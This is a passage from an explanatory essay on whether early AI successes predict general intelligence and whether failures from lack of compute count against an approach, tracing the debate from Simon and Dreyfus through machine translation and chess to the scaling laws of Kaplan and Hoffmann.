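# Does early success of an AI approach predict general intelligence, and does failure for lack of resources count against it?

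## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Since the 1950s researchers have tried several approaches, meaning families of methods that share a core idea about how to produce intelligence, such as writing the rules of reasoning into a program by hand or letting a program adjust itself to examples. Many of these researchers have had a larger goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the ability to learn and perform nearly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and this disagreement is the real source of some disputes about progress.

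Nobody can confirm that an approach leads to general intelligence until someone has achieved it with that approach. Meanwhile, researchers go by early results, and two inferences from those results have shaped the field. The first is that if a method does some intelligent things, more of it will give general intelligence. The second is that a project failed because its idea was wrong. Critics dispute both inferences because easy conditions may explain much of an early success, and a slow machine or a small budget may explain much of a failure.

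### The two inferences at work

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the classic inference from early success to general intelligence. Simon delivered their joint lecture, printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. He said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the foreseeable future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length, including his evidence. He and Newell, with their colleague J. C. Shaw, had a program that found proofs of theorems. Another program had learned to tell two letters apart by their shapes. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music in the style of Palestrina.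 Simon admitted that the examples were still very few, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to speak of machines that think and learn without carefully defining those words, and Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean for people. If finding a proof in logic is thinking in the full human sense, a machine that does it can already think and needs only more of that ability. But if finding a proof is one narrow skill, we still need an argument that the machine can go from that skill to the whole range of human problems.

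Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, are the best-known case of the inference from failure. In the 1980s, a way of training networks with several layers raised great hopes but fell short of them, and many researchers concluded that networks with many layers were too difficult to train. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the network that changed researchers' minds. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they wrote that the earlier conclusion was incorrect and that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. The case is strong, but it comes from researchers whose approach succeeded, and people rarely write such accounts of projects that would have failed on any machine.

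### Three things people call scaling up

Both inferences depend on how a method would perform if it were scaled up. "Scaling up" can mean putting more resources into the same task, attempting larger instances of the same problem, or taking on more kinds of task.

Suppose someone has forgotten the code of a bicycle lock and tries every setting in turn. A lock with three dials has 1,000 settings, which take at most 17 minutes to try at one a second. A motor that turns the dials ten times as fast cuts that to under two minutes. A lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, which would take more than 300 years by hand and more than 30 with the motor. Researchers call this combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities a program must examine grows exponentially as the problem gets larger. Trying every setting would not help with a flat tyre at any speed, because a puncture has no settings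 to try.

General intelligence requires handling many kinds of task, and Simon's list was weakest on this point. The list covered a wide range, but its items were separate programs, several of them from separate research centres. It showed that programmers could write programs for several kinds of task, but not that one program, given a faster computer, would extend from one kind to the next. Simon and Newell could point to a common idea, problem solving by rules of thumb, but the inference depended on that idea also working on the many problems nobody had yet tried.

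"Scaling" now mostly means increasing a method's compute, data or model size while keeping its core idea. Compute is the amount of calculation used, which researchers measure in processor-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

### Training, parameters and benchmarks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. They are typically random at the start, so the output is useless. During training, a program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly that way. Backpropagation is the procedure that finds those directions by working backwards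 through the layers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that each round changes little, and that the network becomes accurate by repeating the process over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples. The 2012 network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million pictures, going through the full set about 90 times.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring, so that different methods can be compared fairly. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, and were usually scored by the share of photographs whose correct label was not among their five best guesses. Benchmarks make early success measurable, but they can also exaggerate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an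 "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### The main approaches since the 1950s

**Symbolic programs** manipulate symbols, such as logical formulas or chess positions, according to rules that programmers write. The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Simon, Newell and Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. To avoid trying every possibility, it used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. Simon, in his memoir of Newell for the National Academy of Sciences, describes heuristic as "the art of guided search".

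**Neural networks** are about as old. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early trainable network, in 1957. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what simple perceptrons could not compute. Interest revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, but by the 1990s most people in machine learning had given up on neural networks again, for reasons many of them thought sufficient at the time.

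**Expert systems**, which companies adopted widely in the 1980s, still used the symbolic approach, but each was built for one narrow job. Programmers interviewed specialists in fields such as medicine and wrote down what they knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules.

**Deep learning** is the training of neural networks with many layers. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when the entry by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. On a larger version of the problem, with 10,184 categories instead of 1,000, the method's error rate was 40.9%, still well below the best published figure of 60.9%. Deep learning also spread to a new kind of task that year. Markoff (2012) reported that students working with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build the network, had won a contest to find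 promising drug molecules. They had no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets, but they still had to design software for the task.

**Large language models** are deep networks that first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of it, a phase called pretraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Most such models use a design called the transformer, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most to one another. A single trained model can summarise, translate and write computer code, so one system now has the range that Simon had to collect from half a dozen programs. Performance across that range is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, found that leading systems excelled on difficult benchmarks but still failed at some basic tasks.

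### What can differ between a failure and a later success

When an idea fails in one decade and works in another, much else has usually changed. Hinton (2015), in the slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why backpropagation had failed, and gave four reasons for the failure. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small. The computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity, the function that turns a unit's summed input into its output.

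Hinton's numbers are rough, and his estimate of the shortfall in compute grew a thousandfold in three years. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, he had said that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. More importantly, two of his four reasons concern resources and two concern the method, so even Hinton, the person most associated with the idea, did not blame hardware alone.

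Eight things can vary between a failed project and a successful one:

| What can differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Compute | Hinton: computers in 1986 were millions of times too slow |
| Type of hardware | Graphics processors (GPUs), which suit the arithmetic of neural networks; the 2012 network ran on two |
| Data | Tens of thousands of labelled images in most earlier collections, 1.2 million in 2012 |
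| Money | Hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop a leading general-purpose system from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Time | Five to six days to train the 2012 network; years of support for a research group |
| Staff | People with the skill to make a temperamental method work; rival methods of the 1990s needed less of it |
| Software | Fast GPU code, which the 2012 team wrote and released |
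| Details of the method | Starting weights, the non-linearity, ways to stop a network from memorising its examples |

These are hard to separate. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that in one test a network with a newer non-linearity reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with the older one. A small change to the method therefore sped up training as much as six times the compute would have. They said they could not have experimented with such large networks without the newer non-linearity.

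It is also not obvious at the time which item on the list is holding a project back. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of existing machines.

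### When a method changes as it grows

Saying that an idea failed in 1986 and succeeded in 2012 assumes that it was the same idea both times. There is a good case for that. MIT Technology Review quotes Jon Cohen, a computational psychologist at Princeton, as saying that all of deep learning, "literally everything", is based on backpropagation. But Hinton's list includes two changes of method, and in Communications of the ACM, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of these networks, credited "simple architectural tricks" along with faster computers and more data.

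Even the researchers doing the work could not always tell which changes were essential. For some years, neural networks seemed to need a preliminary stage in which they learned one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Hinton's group used this stage in 2009 to beat the best earlier result on a speech recognition test, and his slides present it as a breakthrough, but the 2012 network did not use it.

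The 2012 paper also forecast that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 error rates had fallen by a further factor of three. The reprint attributes that fall to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", so the results did improve as forecast, but not through faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone.

The answer can depend entirely on how the approach is defined. If the approach is "networks that learn from examples", the 1980s projects had the right idea but lacked the resources. If it is "networks with the starting weights and non-linearity of 1986", it failed and a different approach replaced it. A broad definition also makes it harder to refute the inference from early success to general intelligence, because the original idea gets credit for whatever anyone adds later. The test is fair only if we name the core idea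 before looking at the outcome. Language models raise the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes their recent gains increasingly to further training after pretraining and to extra compute at the time of use, and less to size alone. People disagree about whether these models still represent the approach of 2020.

### Four views

The debate has four main positions. One is that an approach's early success is little evidence of whether it will lead to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the opposite assumption the first-step fallacy, a name he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Supporters of scaling have measured steady improvement as models receive more compute and data, and they hold that models will keep improving this way until they reach general intelligence. Others argue that past projects failed for lack of resources, so their failure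 is weak evidence against their ideas. Critics of today's methods believe that the methods lack a necessary component that scaling cannot supply.

Some of these views are compatible: a person can think that neither early success nor failure on a weak machine proves much. The direct disagreement is between those who expect scaling to be enough and those who think something is missing, and even they may agree about every result so far and differ only in what they expect next.

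## The view that a first success says little about reaching the goal

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, had worked on translation by computer since the early 1950s. By 1960 he had decided that his colleagues were misreading their progress. They had solved many problems in their first year, and many of these colleagues felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought they had solved the simplest problems and that the few left were "very hard indeed".

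Hubert Dreyfus turned this complaint into a general argument. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) describes how he came to it. He was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, hired him to assess the AI work of Newell and Simon. They vigorously attacked his report, but RAND released it anyway.

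### The tree and the moon

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The climber does get a few metres closer, but he can't reach the moon by climbing further.

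As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. A program has done some limited task that takes intelligence in people.
2. This brings general intelligence nearer only if more steps of the same kind would eventually reach it.
3. The program could have done the limited task whether or not further steps of that kind would reach the goal.
4. So the success alone is no reason to expect general intelligence from the approach.

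Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus held slightly different versions of this view. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel said that learning to do something a little is a much smaller step than going on to do it well. A researcher who accepts this should expect the rest of the work to take longer. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel too generous, because an early success counts as even an easy first step only if there is reason to believe that more steps like it would reach the goal. He suspected that some AI programs led away from the goal. He later added that calling something a "first step" assumes there will be a successful last one.

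Dreyfus also had to explain why progress had slowed. In 1965 he considered whether AI resembled an object approaching the speed of light, which needs more and more energy for each gain in speed, or the man in the tree. He chose the tree because programs had done well on problems they could solve by "counting out", his term for going through the possibilities one at a time. Chess players count out too, but first they notice that something on the board looks promising, and Dreyfus saw no evidence that they do this by a faster, unconscious count. If he was right, the programs could count out but had no means of learning to notice what looks promising.

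Supporters of AI such as Feigenbaum and Feldman answered that no evidence, argument or theorem had shown an insurmountable hurdle to reaching the goal. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have, with the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence, and every sentence still made sense. The parody is fair, because the lack of proof that a goal is impossible is not evidence that a particular method will reach it.

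Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the argument and applied it to deep learning. The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She cites claims about IBM's question-answering system Watson and about GPT-3 that use the language of first steps, and she quotes Stuart Dreyfus's version of the comparison, in which a monkey climbs the tree.

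The second fallacy Mitchell describes, judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for us, helps to explain why early results impress people so much. Chess has been easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. Programs therefore often succeed first at tasks that people associate with cleverness, and observers credit them with everything else a clever person can do. Mitchell wrote that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing, and she did not conclude that deep learning must fail.

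None of this shows that any particular success is misleading. We can show that only if we know how a method can do well on a small task and then fail on a large one.

### Combinatorial explosion

In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Mitchell describes the report as extremely negative about the field's prospects, and sharp cuts in funding followed. Lighthill's main technical argument was that researchers had underestimated combinatorial explosion. They had tested programs on problems small enough to search, and the programs became useless on larger ones.

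Suppose a program has 10 options at each step and can check a million sequences of steps per second. To look *d* steps ahead, it must check 10^*d* sequences.

| Steps ahead | Sequences to check | Time at a million a second | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years | about 3,000 years |

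Each extra step multiplies the work by 10, so a twenty-step problem takes far more than four times as long as a five-step one, although an audience that saw the program solve five-step problems instantly might reasonably guess four. A machine 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. In general, a machine *k* times faster gains log *k* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of options at each step. With 30 options, a typical figure for chess, a machine 1,000 times faster gains about two steps.

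Reducing the number of options helps far more. If a rule of thumb could cut them from 10 to 3, the twenty-step search would take about an hour on the original machine. Newell and Simon's programs used heuristics for this purpose, so the calculation does not prove that their approach was hopeless. But early successes could not show whether heuristics would keep the number of options low on hard problems. The 52 theorems on which Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist, for example, were too easy to show whether heuristics were needed. Dreyfus noted that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all of them in under five minutes without heuristics.

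### Miniature worlds

A program can also succeed because its programmers left most of the world out of its task. Feigenbaum and Feldman's anthology included a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary, and the editors called it an important initial step towards explaining comprehension. Dreyfus cited this as an example of how absurd their idea of progress was.

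SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at MIT around 1970, was much more convincing. A user typed ordinary English sentences, and the program moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table. SHRDLU could work out what the word "it" referred to and say what it had done and why.

The instruction "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous. It could mean that SHRDLU should set the blue pyramid on a block that is already in the box, or that it should take the blue pyramid that is now on a block and put it in the box. SHRDLU could check the scene and discard the second reading if no blue pyramid stood on a block. The check was reliable because the program had a complete list of the objects, their positions and everything that could happen to them.

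SHRDLU's tabletop world contained so few facts that the program could consult any of them. This simplification removed the problem of relevance, which was the hard part of understanding ordinary speech. Programmers extending SHRDLU to a kitchen or a law court would have had to supply new facts and a way to find the few that bear on a particular sentence. Defenders of such miniature worlds compared them to the simplified cases that physicists study, but a physicist who begins with a ball rolling on a frictionless slope can add friction later as one more term in the same equation.

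Winograd gave up the approach and later became a critic of it. SHRDLU had shown that grammar, meaning and reasoning about a scene could work together in one program, a real result in computer science, but not that the program could work without a complete list of what exists.

### Knowledge hidden in the set-up

Programmers can also put much of the intelligence into a program without noticing. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who studied pattern recognition, acknowledged this in a paper that Dreyfus quotes. Programs of the time could learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but a person first had to choose the features for telling them apart. Selfridge and Neisser wrote that the effectiveness of every such program depended on the ingenuity of its programmers.

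The best-studied case is AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s. AM began with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It had no set problem to solve. It worked through a list of possible tasks, most interesting first, and arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. To many readers, this looked like a machine doing mathematics on its own initiative. But AM produced little of value after that.

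Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared Lenat's general account of AM with the details he had given of the program and found that they did not match. Lenat had described a simple, uniform mechanism that applied general heuristics, but some important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose rules or on procedures he had not fully explained. Readers could not tell how much of a discovery came from the general method and how much from how Lenat had written the program.

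In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown published their own diagnosis, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They defended AM as a real achievement but attributed its success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing old ones slightly. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful one. For example, one Lisp definition of list equality compares the first items of two lists, then does the same with the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, and small changes mostly produced nonsense.

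Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, although Lenat guided it and chose among its results. Small changes to a heuristic's Lisp code seldom produced a useful new heuristic, so Lenat had to design a language in which small changes would produce useful ones. People also had to find a suitable representation for each new field. Lenat then turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

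Ritchie and Hanna doubted that AM had worked as described, and Lenat and Brown explained why it had worked for a time. Both papers warn against expecting AM to keep making discoveries at its early rate, since people had supplied much of what made that rate possible. But Lenat and Brown's paper also shows that finding out what caused a first success can teach a good deal.

### Machine translation

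The fallacy got its name from the example of computer translation, which has since become a success. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system in New York that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that within five years, perhaps three, machines would translate texts in important fields in several languages.

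The demonstration used a very small domain and relied on knowledge hidden in the set-up. The organisers had chosen the sentences in advance. Each Russian word had at most two English equivalents in the dictionary, along with codes that determined which one the computer chose and when it changed the word order. These codes worked for 250 words and a known set of sentences. A full dictionary has tens of thousands of words, many with several meanings, and the right choice may depend on anything else in the text.

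Bar-Hillel objected that choosing the right meaning of a word often depends on facts about the world. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John found the toy box he had been looking for. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, since toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. No rule of grammar settles this, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that programmers could supply a computer with everything a reader knows. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and recommended that machines assist human translators.

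According to Dreyfus, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation research by 1965 and had mainly learned how complex language is. The next year the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had set up to review the work, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no immediate prospect of a useful system. Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial* links the report to a fall in funding.

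Some groups continued with hand-written rules. The US Air Force began using Systran, a rule-based system, in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it later. It gave readers the gist of texts they could not otherwise have read. The approach was useful, but it fell well short of what Dostert and his colleagues had expected.

The next large advance came from people who stopped writing rules. Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French, to have a program estimate how often each word in one language corresponds to each word in the other. To translate a French sentence *f*, their system looked for the English sentence *e* that maximized P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that the French sentence would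 appear as its translation. The program estimated both probabilities from examples, so nobody had to write down what a word means.

Neural networks then replaced these statistical systems. In 2016 Google introduced a network that reads a whole sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported that on simple, isolated sentences it made about 60% fewer errors than the company's previous system. Today's language models usually choose the right meaning of "pen" in the example about John's box, although nobody has entered the sizes of boxes and pens for them.

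People who watched the 1954 demonstration and expected larger dictionaries and more rules to produce good translation were wrong, for roughly the reasons Bar-Hillel gave. This supports the first-step argument, since the early success was a poor guide to what the method could do. But Bar-Hillel was also wrong to think the goal was unattainable. He assumed that people would have to enter the necessary knowledge by hand, and did not foresee that a program could get enough of it from text.

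Dreyfus had allowed for success by another route. He wrote that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus. Machine translation fits this comparison well, since it began with hand-written rules and succeeded by learning from examples. Dreyfus and his brother describe these two approaches as rival schools from the field's early years. However, the systems that succeeded run on digital computers, whereas Dreyfus had expected the other route to need a different kind of machine because he thought digital computers could not handle ambiguity as people do.

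His gold comparison also makes the argument hard to refute, because a critic can say that any method that succeeds is a different method. Critics, like supporters, have to name the core idea in advance, and they also have to say what it will fail to do. The mathematician Warren Weaver had already suggested the statistical idea in 1949, five years before the Georgetown demonstration, but computers were too weak and there was far too little machine-readable text to try it properly. This history is therefore a reason not to dismiss an idea that nobody had the means to test, as well as a reason not to read much into an early success.

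### Papert's reply and the record on chess

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, gave the fullest early answer to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). The draft is long and often scornful, but several of its objections are good. Papert complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the machines of AI's first decade had failed at some tasks, one could still ask how a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Papert was also almost certain that the early chess programs had been full of programming errors, because they had played so few games.

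Papert also accused Dreyfus of mistaking accidental features of experiments for essential ones. Dreyfus had noted that MIT's robot needed minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the delay came from a slow electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it made their programs easier to change. He added that they had cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's article was in press.

Papert distinguished four barriers to a mildly intelligent robot: things no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money and lack of skilled people. He thought intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so he expected money and people to be the main constraints. But a lack of money or people can be blamed for any failure. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, recalls that the philosopher Daniel Dennett later blamed the stalling of an ambitious robot project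 on a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus was disappointed that nobody had published an account of the failure and the mistaken assumptions behind it.

Papert's point about scale also counts against the optimists. He found it almost perverse to attach importance to the failures of very small experiments, which had involved less programming than creating a new computer language. If he was right, the successes of such experiments were slight evidence too. He wrote only that researchers could treat success in limited areas as an indication of how to go forward. Papert's claim is much weaker than Simon's forecast that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems, and Dreyfus's argument does little to damage it.

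Dreyfus had been most specific about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction. But in his report he had also placed chess among the activities in which significant developments would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Papert saw that this left Dreyfus a choice. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus's theory had failed in its clearest case. If it was not, his theory amounted only to the claim that machines would not play better than most people, or in the same way, and researchers could accept that without giving up their goal.

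Their dispute was about whether chess differs from checkers in kind or only in degree. Dreyfus thought that a program could play good checkers by exploring every possibility up to twenty moves ahead, but that chess had too many possibilities for this. Papert replied that checkers did too. With only five options a turn, there are 5^20 sequences, about 95 trillion, and a computer that needed a few microseconds for each would take centuries to play a game. Papert's rough averages were 7 options a turn in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead would then mean exploring about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. At a million sequences a second, this takes about an eighth of a second for checkers and 12 minutes for chess. That gap is large, but faster machines and better programs could narrow it.

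Dreyfus said that existing heuristics must either exclude some good moves or risk exponential growth. But chess programmers of the 1960s already had a way to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, so they could narrow the search without missing a better one. In the best case this reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root, which lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time. The growth was still exponential, but a program only had to look further ahead than its opponent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching faster.

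In chess, then, more steps of the same kind did reach the goal. Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten-year forecast would fail, but wrong about where the method would stop. Both men made the mistake of drawing a confident conclusion about a distant result from a few years of weak programs, Simon because the programs had worked at all and Dreyfus because they had not improved.

### What a first step can show

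A more general objection is that if the argument were right, people could learn nothing from any first step, even though every successful technology began with one. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but it was clearly evidence about longer flights.

The weak point is the third premise, that the program could have succeeded whether or not its approach led to the goal. Even if that is true, success may be much more probable in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an approach which leads to general intelligence would be certain to pass some early test. If nine in ten dead-end approaches would also pass, the ratio is only about 1.1, and a pass is very weak evidence. If only one in a hundred would pass, the ratio is 100, and a pass is strong evidence.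 Nobody can calculate these numbers for real AI programs, but the example shows that a test is more informative when fewer dead-end approaches would pass it. A five-step search problem or a table of blocks is a poor test because many dead-end approaches can handle it.

The conclusion should therefore be narrowed to say that a first success is evidence for reaching the goal to the extent that the remaining steps are of the same kind as the first. Dreyfus came close to saying this in 1972, when he asked for a reason to believe that more such steps would follow. The twelve-second flight easily meets this condition, because a longer flight needs more fuel, more power and better control of the same sort of machine. The Georgetown demonstration does not meet it, because more dictionary entries would not have enabled a computer to work out which kind of pen could hold a box.

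Under this version, optimists have to say what the remaining steps are, and critics have to name a step of a different kind and explain why the method cannot take it. Neither side can always do this in advance. Dreyfus, for example, thought that chess required a sense of the whole board that no search could replace. His description of how people play was plausible, but it turned out to be a bad guide to what a machine needed.

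Measurement can sometimes help show, though, whether a first success will extend to the goal. In the 1960s, Ross Quillian wrote a program that stored word meanings in a network, and he hoped it would eventually learn new words from definitions that used words it already had. It held only 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky estimated that this amounted to a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. Dreyfus asked whether the stored data grew linearly or exponentially as Quillian added words. With linear growth, a vocabulary of 60,000 words would take about a thousand times as much storage, which later computers could easily provide, but with exponential growth no computer would ever be large enough. Quillian could have begun to find out by adding words and recording how much the network grew, but Dreyfus could find no such figures.

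## The view that steady improvement with scale will continue to general intelligence

Supporters of scaling have the kind of record that Dreyfus could not find for Quillian's program. Researchers have trained hundreds of language models of widely varying size and found that their error falls close to a smooth curve when plotted against size, data and compute. A single demonstration, such as the 60 sentences in New York, shows what a method can do at one size, on examples its organisers chose. A curve is much harder to arrange, because any of the larger models could have missed it. If larger models keep landing on the curve fitted to smaller ones while compute grows a hundred-million-fold, then supporters, unlike the man in the tree, have good reason to think the next tenfold increase will continue the trend.

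Few people dispute the curve itself. They dispute what it measures, and whether general intelligence is somewhere along it.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this idea, which is older than the curves, is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. In his account, computation gets exponentially cheaper, but not by much within one research project, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This helps immediately, but much more computation soon becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes their programs.

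Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Most chess programmers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and he recalled their dismay when Deep Blue won by massive search. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best. It is not enough to predict how capable the best method will become, so supporters needed measurements for that. Search, for example, beat other methods at chess but did not lead to general intelligence.

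### Kaplan's curves

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss measures its prediction error and is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss would be about 2.3 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, and zero if it gave each a probability of one.

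Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were not holding the model back. For compute, the law was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. With 100 times the compute, the loss falls by about a fifth. Doubling the number of parameters cuts it by about 5%. These relations held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

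Two of their other findings strengthen the case. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from a lucky design. Models that became better at predicting the kind of text they had trained on also became better at predicting other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia articles, though their loss on those was higher by a roughly constant amount.

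GPT-3 provided a much larger test within months, with over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3's loss continued to follow Kaplan's curve for several more orders of magnitude of compute. He had expected the gains to be tailing off by that size.

### Hoffmann's formula

Kaplan and colleagues also gave mistaken advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that a tenfold increase in compute should make size and data each grow by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the difference to the training schedule. A network learns best if the adjustments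 to its weights get smaller towards the end of training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

DeepMind tested this advice by building a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This was a real forecast, since it was based on models with no more than about 16 billion parameters. But smooth curves can also mislead. Kaplan's had looked just as smooth, and developers who followed them built models several times too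 large for their compute budgets.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- **L** is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
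- **A / N^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
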